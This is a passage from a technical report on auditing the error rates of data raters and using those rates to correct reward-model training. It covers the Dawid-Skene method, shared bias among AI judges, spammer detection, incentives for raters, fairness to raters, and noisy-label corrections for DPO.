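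Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested their predictions on two sets of real answers. In one, 155 undergraduates estimated the prices of 80 household items from shops such as Amazon and Costco. In the other, 386 people predicted the margin of victory in 245 American football games, and the researchers used professional bookmakers' predictions as the correct answers. The predicted best number of gold items closely matched the football results. It was somewhat too low for the prices, but following it would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

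The football forecasters had no common bias but differed in how noisy they were. The students all tended to guess prices too low, and comparing them with each other could not reveal this bias.

### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Some methods estimate error rates without gold items. The best-known one comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). It was devised for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. It is still a standard way to combine labels from paid raters.

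The method usually starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as provisionally correct. It uses those answers to estimate a confusion matrix for each rater, then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater chooses A for an item and two choose B. The first rater's accuracy is currently estimated at 90% and the others' at 60%, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If A is correct, the probability of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though most raters chose B. When the method next updates the matrices, it counts this item as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each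 of the others.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Assume that raters err independently, and that each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. For a rater with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a random one. The share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree, then equals a₁a₂. Call this c₁₂. Three raters give three such equations, and combining them gives

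a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the differences between their agreement and disagreement rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first rater is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

There is a second solution, in which a₁ is −0.8 and the three raters are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. As with the InstructGPT raters, agreement alone cannot rule it out. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This is reasonable when most judges are right about most items.

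### When raters share a mistake

The assumption that raters err independently is harder to defend. Suppose that one item in five pairs a showy wrong answer with a dull right one, like the two answers about the Suez Canal, and that every rater picks the showy answer. On the other items, each rater is right 95% of the time, independently of the other raters. Their true accuracy is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. Any two of them agree on all the showy items and on 90.5% of the others, or 92.4% overall. From that figure, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 96%. Because the method counts shared mistakes as correct answers, it estimates an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 24%.

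Hiring more raters of the same kind leaves the estimate at 96%. Gold items would correct it only if they also included showy wrong answers. If the gold items were invented timetables without such answers, these raters might well score 95%, and the developer would have two seemingly independent reasons to trust them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared mistakes among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, on 1,000 items whose answer key was based on the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, this makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would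 have been wrong together about 0.02% of the time.

On these items, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other sets of items, it did about as well as the majority or slightly better. Human errors in the same data seemed less correlated, and Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. But the answer key was those same people's majority view, so a mistake that most of them shared was counted as correct.

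*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests the estimated error rates more directly. Two models cannot both accept a false claim more often than the more accurate of them does, so the researchers used Dawid-Skene estimates to set a ceiling on shared mistakes and compared it with the true rate. On claims about film reviews, the true rate exceeded the ceiling for 51 to 53 of 78 pairs of models, depending on how the researchers extracted the models' verdicts. On three other datasets, it exceeded the ceiling for at most about four pairs in ten, and in two settings for none. How badly shared bias distorts the estimates evidently depends on the material, and a developer without an answer key cannot tell how distorted they are.

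Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared mistakes. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges who accept both have made the same mistake. In their example, two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten they also accept the true claim, so these shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. In the other four the judges are consistently wrong, which looks the same as being consistently right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the verdicts can separate the two without an added assumption. Because of this uncertainty, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, tracks the probability of a shared bias alongside the probability that a label is correct.

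Shared bias between raters is not the only kind of clustering that can mislead. One rater's mistakes may cluster too, and this can improve a reliability coefficient, a statistic that many developers would take as a sign of quality. Zhu studied one such coefficient, KR-20, which is high when answers that meet one requirement on a checklist tend to meet the others. With K requirements, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²),

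where pⱼ is the share of answers credited with requirement j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. If a judge wrongly credits one answer with several claims, that answer's total rises by several points. Mistakes that pile up in this way tend to spread the totals out, which increases s² and with it the coefficient.

A program assembled the science answers in Zhu's study from known sentences, so the correct verdicts were known. When Zhu simulated mistakes at the AI judge's actual rates but scattered them independently, KR-20 averaged 0.470. It was 0.522 with the judge's real mistakes, which were concentrated in certain questions and answers, and 0.523 with the correct verdicts. KR-20 alone therefore could not have distinguished the judge from a perfect one. The near-match is partly a coincidence, since the study used a single judge on 13 questions, but a further simulation supports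 the general point that KR-20 does not show how often a judge is wrong. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Gold items avoid these problems only to the extent that their key is right. Suppose a rater's true error rate on a two-option task is 5% and the key is wrong for 3% of items, independently of the rater. The rater appears to be wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

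0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.077.

If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a rater with a true error rate of 5% appears to have one of 7.7%. Mistakes in the key distort the best raters' scores the most. A perfect rater appears to be wrong 3% of the time, while a random clicker's error rate stays at 50%. Good raters therefore look more alike than they are.

A developer who knows the key's error rate can correct the apparent error rate by subtracting the key's error rate, then dividing by one minus twice the key's error rate. Here, (0.077 − 0.03)/0.94 gives back 5%. The correction fails if the key and the rater tend to be wrong about the same items. If a trusted expert wrote the key and made the same mistakes as the rater, every mistake in the key could hide one of the rater's, and the apparent error rate would be only 2%. A bug in a program is less likely to coincide with human misreadings,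 so a generated key should usually make raters look worse than they are.

Such bugs tend to affect a whole type of item, which makes them easier to find. If nearly all the raters who do well elsewhere fail calendar questions that run past New Year, the answer key may be wrong. But a correct item that misleads nearly everyone produces the same pattern, so someone has to work through a few of the items by hand to find out whether the raters or the program made the mistake. A developer who instead deletes every item that most raters miss will also delete the evidence of shared bias.

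### Difficulty and format

Even with an accurate key and plenty of items, a test gives a rater's error rate only for items like those it contains. Small changes in how a task is set can change that rate a great deal. Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*, asked about 40 people to judge answers to ten reading-comprehension questions. One group decided whether a single answer to each question was correct, while the other saw the same answer beside a second one and chose the more correct of the two. Accuracy was 73% for single answers and 86% for comparisons, although guessing would give 50% in both.

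The study was small, Henkel and Hills wrote the answer key themselves, and they did not assign people to the groups entirely at random. But there is good reason to expect a difference in this direction. A person judging one answer has to decide how good is good enough, and may be too strict or too lenient, while a person comparing two answers needs no such standard and has two pieces of evidence. In the usual statistical model of such judgments, someone who is right 73% of the time on single answers, with a perfectly placed standard, would be right about 81% of the time on comparisons. Badly placed standards could account for the rest of the difference. Gold items made of paired answers would therefore overstate raters' accuracy if their real work is to score answers one at a time.

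Difficulty has a similar effect. A rater might be wrong on 2% of easy items, 10% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 14%. If 70% of the target items are easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, the rater's error rate on them is 6.4%. If 10% are easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, it is 21.2%. A developer who knows the mix can calculate the right figure from the three rates. But a setting in the program, such as the number of changes, determines how difficult a timetable item is, and target items have no such setting.

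One alternative is to estimate difficulty from the raters' responses. Jin and colleagues describe a model called GLAD, in which a rater with skill e is right about an item of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−e/exp(d))),

where the large e on the left of the exponent is the mathematical constant 2.718. A rater with a skill of 3 is right 95% of the time when d is 0, 75% when it is 1 and 60% when it is 2. Like the Dawid-Skene method, GLAD can estimate all of its numbers without a key, so it too relies on the majority usually being right. As an item gets harder, the probability of a correct answer falls towards 50%, but for a rater with any positive skill it never falls below. The model can therefore describe an item that leaves raters guessing, but not one like the Suez Canal pair, where a careful rater may be more likely to choose the wrong answer than someone flipping a coin.

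## Telling spammers from careless, mistaken and hostile raters

A rater's error rate may not be enough for a developer to decide what to do about the errors. A rater who reads every item but has misunderstood one rule may have the same error rate as one who clicks without reading. The first needs an explanation, while the second costs as much per label as a good rater and contributes nothing.

### A score for spammers

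Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as a rater whose labels are independent of the truth, so they are as likely to answer A when A is correct as when B is. The definition doesn't depend on motive, and it covers both people who never look at the items and people who look at every one but don't understand the task at all.

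With two options, a rater's confusion matrix comes down to two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of items with the correct answer A that the rater labels A. Specificity is the share of items with the correct answer B that the rater labels B. The score is

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

A spammer answers A equally often in both cases, so the two numbers add up to 1 and the score is 0. A perfect rater scores 1.

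Suppose raters label business listings A for "correct" or B for "faulty", and 90% of the listings are correct. One rater always answers A, and another clicks at random. A third is careful but mistakes a restaurant's own page on a booking site for another company's page, and so rejects 40% of the correct listings. A fourth could get 95% right but deliberately reverses every answer.

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score | Accuracy |
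|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Careful, confuses two categories | 60% | 100% | 0.36 | 64% |
| Reverses every answer | 5% | 5% | 0.81 | 5% |

Ranking the raters by plain accuracy puts the one who never reads a listing first and the one whose labels carry the most information last. This is partly because accuracy, unlike the score, depends on how common each correct answer is. A test with equal numbers of correct and faulty listings would lower the first rater to 50% and raise the third to 80%, but leave the fourth at 5%.

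Reversed labels are informative because they depend strongly on the truth. The fourth rater answers B for 95% of correct listings and only 5% of faulty ones, so each B multiplies the odds that the listing is correct by 19. An answer from either spammer doesn't change the odds. A developer who notices the reversal can swap all of the fourth rater's past labels, and 95% of them will then be right. The Dawid-Skene method makes this swap automatically, as long as most of the other raters are honest.

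Keeping such a person on is riskier, because the swap works only while the rater reverses everything. Someone who reverses a random half of their answers is a spammer, however closely they read. Squaring can also give a saboteur and a good rater the same score. A rater with 95% on both measures scores 0.81 too, so the developer has to check whether the sum inside the brackets is positive or negative. On short tests, squaring also gives random clickers a small positive score on average, which can look like skill. With ten items of each kind, that average is 0.05.

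In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis gives a more extreme case in which accuracy ranks raters in the wrong order. Workers sorted websites into four categories, from suitable for everyone to pornographic, and one spammer marked almost every site as suitable for everyone. If 85% of sites really are, a worker who always gives that answer is wrong only 15% of the time. Ipeirotis compares this with the chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising company, whose standards were so strict that 73% of the labels were wrong. But the executive was consistently strict. For example, every site the executive labelled "parental guidance" was in fact suitable for everyone. If the developer translates each of the executive's labels into the category it most probably stands for, the executive's error rate falls to 5%, while the same correction leaves the spammer's at 15%.

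Raykar and Yu extend their score to more than two categories by measuring how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ. The spammer's rows are identical, so the spammer scores 0. The executive scores 0.75.

### Careless raters and mistaken ones

Many poor raters are careless or mistaken rather than spammers or saboteurs. In their work on bonuses, Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who judges some share of the items properly and flips a coin on the rest. The score is then proportional to the square of that share. A rater who reads only 60% of the listings, and is right about 95% of those, scores 0.6² × 0.81, or 0.29. That is close to the 0.36 of the careful rater who misjudged booking pages, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which problem a rater has.

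The pattern of a rater's errors usually distinguishes a mistaken rater from a careless one. A rater who is mistaken about booking pages fails items about them and almost nothing else. A careless rater makes errors on all kinds of items, including ones so easy that anyone who read them would get them right. Generated items help here because the program records which kind of error it put into each item and how hard it made the item.

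Attention checks are a weaker tool for this. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Some gold items were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer, and others were attention checks containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary items between raters who got all their gold items right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger when the gold items were realistic. Someone skimming can spot and obey an instruction, but has to read a realistic comparison to answer it. The gold and ordinary items came from the same dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether passing predicts good judgment on other work.

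A rater who guesses because time has run out produces the same data as one who doesn't care, so apparent carelessness may be the employer's doing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. Among those whose employers expected them to meet an average time per task, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

### Reaching a verdict quickly

Deciding whether a rater is guessing takes far fewer gold items than measuring their error rate. A sequential test updates the evidence after each gold item and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

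Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a good rater, who is wrong on 10% of items, from a random clicker, who is wrong on 50%. A wrong answer is five times as likely from the clicker as from the good rater, and a right answer is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, times as likely. The test adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each wrong answer adds 1.61 to the total and each right answer subtracts 0.59. The test flags the rater as a clicker if the total reaches 4.6 and clears them if it reaches −4.6. At 4.6, the answers so far are about 99 times as likely from a clicker as from a good rater, and at −4.6 they are about 99 times as likely from a good rater.

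The test flags a rater who gets the first three items wrong and clears one who gets the first eight right. On average, it takes about 10 items to reach a verdict on a random clicker and about 13 on a good rater, and it is wrong less than 1% of the time for each. A fixed-length test would need 25 items to be that reliable.

The test assumes that every rater is either good or a clicker. For a rater whose true error rate is about 27%, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then takes more than 25 items on average to reach a verdict, and either verdict is about equally likely. A saboteur who reverses every answer usually gets flagged as a clicker after three items, so somebody has to look at the answers to tell the two apart. The gold items must also be balanced, because a rater who always answers A would pass as good if A were the right answer to 90% of them.

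### Why many flagged raters are honest

Suppose 5% of 1,000 raters are spammers, and a test correctly classifies 95% of spammers and 95% of honest raters. It will flag about 47 of the 50 spammers. Because honest raters far outnumber spammers, it will also flag about 47 of the 950 honest raters, so half of the people it flags will be honest.

If 50 of 1,000 raters were spammers, a test that is right 99% of the time would flag nearly all of them and nine or ten honest raters, so about one flagged rater in six would be honest. But if only 1% of the raters were spammers, a test that is right 95% of the time would flag about five honest raters for every spammer. Developers rarely know how common spammers are, so they cannot tell how many of the raters they are about to dismiss are honest.

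False alarms also build up over time. If the developer tests everyone weekly, with a 1% risk of a false alarm each time, an honest rater has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Retesting helps a lot when the first failure was bad luck. In the first example, about 45 spammers and two or three honest raters would fail both the first test and a second, equally reliable one. Retesting helps much less when an honest rater misunderstood the task, because that person will probably fail again. The second test should therefore use a different kind of item, and ideally a person should review the failed answers before it is given.

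### Making guessing unprofitable

Gold items can also influence raters who never fail one. A rater who guesses saves effort but risks a penalty. If gold items make up 5% of the work and guesses fail half the time, each guess has a 2.5% chance of a penalty. If guessing saves 10 cents of effort, the penalty must exceed $0.10/0.025, or $4, to outweigh the saving on average. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 10 cents is 24 seconds of work and $4 is 16 minutes.

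Honest raters also fail some gold items. If care reduces the chance of failing one from 50% to 10%, the penalty has to rise to $5. A careful rater would then lose an average of 2.5 cents per item rated.

Few developers could charge such a fine. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few checks are enough if penalties are harsh enough, but that pay cannot fall below zero in most real applications. If a rater could lose at most the 50 cents paid for the item, half of all items would have to be gold.

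Dismissal is a larger penalty. When 5% of items are gold, a rater who clicks at random gets through about 200 items before the sequential test reaches a decision, which saves them $20 of effort. The threat of dismissal should therefore deter anyone who values the job at more than $20.

Testing raters with gold items, whose answers are known, is less effective against those who ease off until they are just above the pass mark. If raters did not adjust their effort to the test, the uncertainty about who passes would fall exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grew. Liu and colleagues prove that with strategic raters, the variance in who passes falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 gold items to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3.

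Ipeirotis objects to pass marks for this reason, and because they remove mediocre workers whose labels are still useful. He proposes paying according to quality instead. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A developer who wants 90% accuracy would therefore pay each of them a third of the full rate. This makes sense as a price for labels, but it may be a very poor wage for someone who is trying.

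He also describes secretly penalizing bad answers with delays, such as slow-loading images. Spammers soon left, and 15% of them began to submit good work. Programs posing as workers were unaffected. A good worker who missed an item would presumably have faced the same delays, with no way of knowing why.

### Paying raters to agree

Gold items cover only a small part of the work, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that paying raters for agreeing with colleagues on the rest makes things worse. In their main example, students grade one another's essays. Judging an essay takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is, so students can all agree by grading on length without reading. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme based only on the students' reports, with no advance information about how their impressions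 are distributed, cannot guarantee that careful and honest grading earns the highest reward.

They then suppose that teaching assistants can grade a few of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistants' grades on those essays. On the others, the teacher can either pay students for agreeing with each other or pay everyone a flat amount. With the flat payment, the assistants need to check fewer essays.

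To see why with raters, suppose that being careful costs a rater 10 cents of effort per item and raises the expected reward on a checked item by $2. If pay for unchecked items is flat, checking 5% of items is enough to make care worthwhile. But suppose the developer instead pays 50 cents for matching a colleague on each unchecked item, and all the colleagues pick the longer answer. A careful rater matches them half the time and so loses 25 cents per unchecked item on average. The checks have to make up for this loss as well as the effort, so the developer must check about 16% of items.

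Xu and colleagues reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the payments in advance, though a developer could raise the rewards instead of checking more items. They also assume that raters who make no effort all form the same impression and so agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 raters who labelled 500 items and earned more for each other rater they outscored. At a fairly high level of effort, paying for simple agreement motivated these raters better than checking 60% of the items would have.

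But the simulated raters answer at random when they make no effort, so they have no shared impression. The dispute is largely about whether lazy raters agree with one another. Lazy raters who compare chatbot answers probably agree, because they can see length and links at a glance, and this favours flat pay. Generated items strengthen the case for flat pay because their answers are already known, whereas Gao and colleagues were trying to limit the use of trusted answers that take an expert's time. However, Gao and colleagues check ordinary essays, so students cannot tell which ones will be checked. Generated items offer the same protection only if they resemble the rest of the work.

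### Raters who use AI

In September 2026 Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another, who admitted to using AI, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, said that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

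It is difficult to confirm that a contractor used AI. An internal document tells the contractors who review others' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to say why they suspect someone. Withholding the reason makes cheating harder to hide, but wrongly accused contractors then have more trouble defending themselves. If few contractors use AI, even careful reviewers will accuse many innocent people for each guilty one, for the same reason as with spammers.

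Gold items should easily catch the contractor who told Cox they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If this person did each half the time, and could have been right 95% of the time if they tried, they would get about 27% of two-option gold items right. The sequential test would usually flag them within five or six items.

AI use is harder to catch because it tends to improve the score. A generated item has fixed rules and contains all the facts needed to solve it, so a program can compute the answer and an AI model usually can too. A rater who gives a train timetable question to a chatbot will probably get the right answer in seconds. The test then measures the chatbot's error rate instead of the rater's.

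Fines for wrong answers can deter raters from guessing, because guesses fail half the time. Using a chatbot also saves effort, but a rater who does so may fail less often than an honest one. In that case, no fine for wrong answers will discourage chatbot use, and a bonus for right answers will reward it.

When a rater uses a chatbot on open-ended items, its preference replaces the rater's, and there is no answer key to check it against. Some of these labels may be good, given how well o3 predicted the average crowdworker in HumanAgencyBench. But the developer is paying for human judgment, and if many raters consult the same chatbot, its mistakes will bias their labels in the same way.

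The best figures on how common AI use is come from online surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs that AI had helped write at least one of each person's free-text answers. The share of respondents with such signs ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers involved AI, so both figures are estimates. Their countermeasures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They also point out that AI models arguably answer ordinary attention and comprehension checks better than people do.

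In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have been using AI. They cite another experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to. They also distinguish people who hand the whole task to AI from those who use it for part of the task, such as translating the instructions. Partial use may help a rater judge better.

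Unlike survey respondents, raters on long contracts could lose their jobs for using AI, but they also have far more tedious work to avoid. The survey figures therefore show that AI use can be widespread, but not how widespread it is among professional raters. The problem is likely to grow. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that AI agents can now complete entire surveys at almost no cost, and that free-text answers distinguish them from people better than fixed choices do. Most generated items ask for a fixed choice, so a developer who needs a trustworthy error rate may have to test at least some raters under supervision.

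### Fairness to raters

Testing takes up honest raters' time, and false alarms cost some of them their income. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 53% of workers said they received no pay for the tests that qualified them for jobs, and 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with grievances may be overrepresented.

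The individual accounts still fit what we would expect if automated tests sometimes flag good workers by mistake. One worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines" and got only a standard reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that the platform keeps its reasons vague to stop scammers, but that it shouldn't punish good people in order to punish bad ones.

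Raters may also do a lot of badly paid work before they reach the better jobs. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that clients on Mechanical Turk often require 5,000 approved tasks. He estimated from workers' online posts that this takes a little over two months, or almost 200 hours. In his own trials on two language tasks, a requirement of 2,500 produced work of about the same quality. He argues that screening questions are no fairer if the people who fail them go unpaid. He prefers that clients offer a short paid task to nearly everyone and invite back those who do well. Raters may do unpaid work even after they are accepted. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that training and meetings at Outlier are mostly unpaid.

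A developer has good reason to hide which items are gold, but that does not justify hiding everything else. It can publish the pass mark and the number of gold items behind each decision, and tell raters how uncertain a score is. Ipeirotis quotes a worker who was distressed at scoring 92% instead of 100%, a gap that on a short test may be due to chance alone. Gold items take as long as other items, so raters should earn the same for them.

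The developer can also have a person check each case before suspending anyone. With 1,000 raters, 5% of them spammers, and a test that is right 99% of the time, the test would flag about 59 people. At ten gold items per person and two minutes per item, a reviewer could check them all in about 20 hours. The review could save nine or ten honest people from suspension, and would also find items where the rater was right and the answer key was wrong.

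## Using measured error rates to correct a reward model

After a developer dismisses the spammers, the remaining raters still sometimes make mistakes despite trying, and the reward model learns from those mistakes too. Once an audit has measured how often these raters are wrong, the developer can account for their error rate in training. Researchers often call this calibrating the reward model, but they also use "calibrating" to mean checking whether the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. *CHARM* (2025) calibrates a reward model by correcting its tendency to overrate the answers of particular chatbots, whereas *RewardUQ* (2026) uses "calibration" to refer to the gap between a predicted probability and the true one.

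A developer can correct a reward model's training by giving the generated items to raters, then using their error rate to adjust what the model learns from the rest of their work. The developer can also check the model's probabilities by giving it the items directly, without raters, and comparing its predictions with the answer key.

### How wrong labels shrink the scores

Suppose that raters who took proper care would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, but that the actual raters flip a share e of their labels, recording the opposite of what they would have chosen with care. A recorded vote for A is then either an unflipped choice of A or a flipped choice of B, so the observed preference for A is

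(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

If the true preference rate is p = 0.8 and the label error rate is e = 0.2, the observed preference rate is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, and a preference of 68% to a gap of 0.75. The reward model therefore learns just over half of the true gap.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps the most. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, an answer that careful raters would choose 99% of the time is preferred in only 79.4% of the observed labels, so the fitted gap is 1.35 instead of the true 4.60. At that error rate, no answer can appear to win more than 80% of the time.

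Shrinking the score gaps can change what the chatbot learns, even though A still scores higher than B. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer a bold style of answering to the ordinary style on three prompts out of four. On the fourth, the bold style goes badly wrong, and 99% prefer the ordinary answer. The bold style's average true score relative to the ordinary style is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 4.60, or −0.11, so training should discourage it. With the shrunken gaps, the average is +0.23, so training encourages it.

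Solving the equation for p gives the correction. Its most revealing form is

p − 0.5 = (observed preference − 0.5) / (1 − 2e).

The correction multiplies the distance from an even split by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the multiplier is 1.67, so the 18 points between 50% and 68% become 30, which recovers the original 80%. At 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information to recover. At any rate below 50%, the correction can strengthen a preference but not reverse it, so if most raters chose the wrong answer, the correction will strengthen the reward model's preference for it.

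### Building the correction into training

A developer with one label per pair never sees the 68%, so the correction has to work on single labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for any task with two possible labels. For a single flip rate, their corrected penalty is

[(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e).

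In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the ordinary penalty was 0.20 for a vote for A and 1.70 for a vote for B. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.30 and 2.20. If a careful rater would have picked A, the actual rater picks it 80% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20, or 0.20. An error-free label would have given the same penalty, which is why statisticians call the corrected penalty unbiased. The general version has a separate flip rate for each correct label, so it can handle raters who favour whichever answer appears first.

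Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the formula to preference training. They worked mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the formula also works for reward models. In one experiment, a small language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true scores for how positive they were. The researchers flipped 40% of the training labels at random. With a reward model trained on these labels, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and the correction raised it to 0.94.

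Those flips were random and evenly spread, as the formula assumes. The flip rate in Anthropic's real helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues assumed 10%. For one model, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 45.8% with ordinary DPO and 51.2% with the correction. For a smaller model, it was 22.2% with ordinary DPO and 24.3% with the correction.

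Both groups of researchers choose the flip rate by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the formula and suggests that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real labels. The choice within that range matters, because an observed preference of 68% becomes 70% if the developer assumes a rate of 5%, and 80% at a rate of 20%. A measured rate would show which value to use, provided that it applies to the target items.

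Another problem is that when the reward model agrees with a label, the unbiased penalty keeps falling as the score gap grows, from −0.30 at a gap of 1.5 to about −3.3 at a gap of 10. A model that can memorise individual pairs may therefore exaggerate its scores without limit. An alternative is to leave the penalty unchanged and apply the flip rate to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. This limits the effect of any single label, however much it contradicts the scores. Christiano and colleagues used this method to allow for 10% random answers, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers are right.

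Some developers instead train on softened labels, such as "80% A" in place of "A". This discourages overconfidence, but it moves the scores in the wrong direction. At a flip rate of 20%, softening turns the observed 68% into 61%, and the fitted gap between scores, which label errors had already narrowed, falls from 0.75 to 0.44.

### Giving better raters more weight

The correction so far uses one error rate for everyone, but an audit produces a rate for each rater. When several raters label the same pair, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by ln((1 − e)/e), the log odds that a rater with error rate e is right. This assumes that raters err independently and that neither answer is more likely to be right beforehand. Adding the weights of the votes for A and subtracting those for B gives the log odds that A is correct.

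A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. This is why one rater of the first kind outweighed two of the second in the Dawid-Skene example. Raters who click at random have a weight of zero. A rater who reverses every answer has a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

When each pair has only one label, there are no votes to combine, but labels from better raters should still have more influence on the reward model. For close pairs, the best weight for a rater's corrected penalties is (1 − 2e)², where e is the rater's error rate. This equals Raykar and Yu's spammer score if the rater is equally accurate whichever answer is better. Consistent with this weight, Chowdhury and colleagues found that training on labels flipped at rate e takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as training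 on clean labels.

| Flip rate | Weight of a vote | Value of a single label | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.81 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.64 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.36 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

One label from a rater who is wrong 5% of the time is worth about 20 labels from a rater who is wrong 40% of the time. This is a strong reason to measure raters individually, but the weights are only as accurate as the measured error rates. A rater who got 20 out of 20 gold items right would get an infinite weight, so the developer should use the pooled estimate of 93%, which gives a weight of 2.64.

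Shared bias is a bigger danger. If ten raters who are each right 80% of the time all choose A, the formula gives odds of about a million to one that A is better. Those odds are meaningless if all ten chose A because it included a link that none of them opened.

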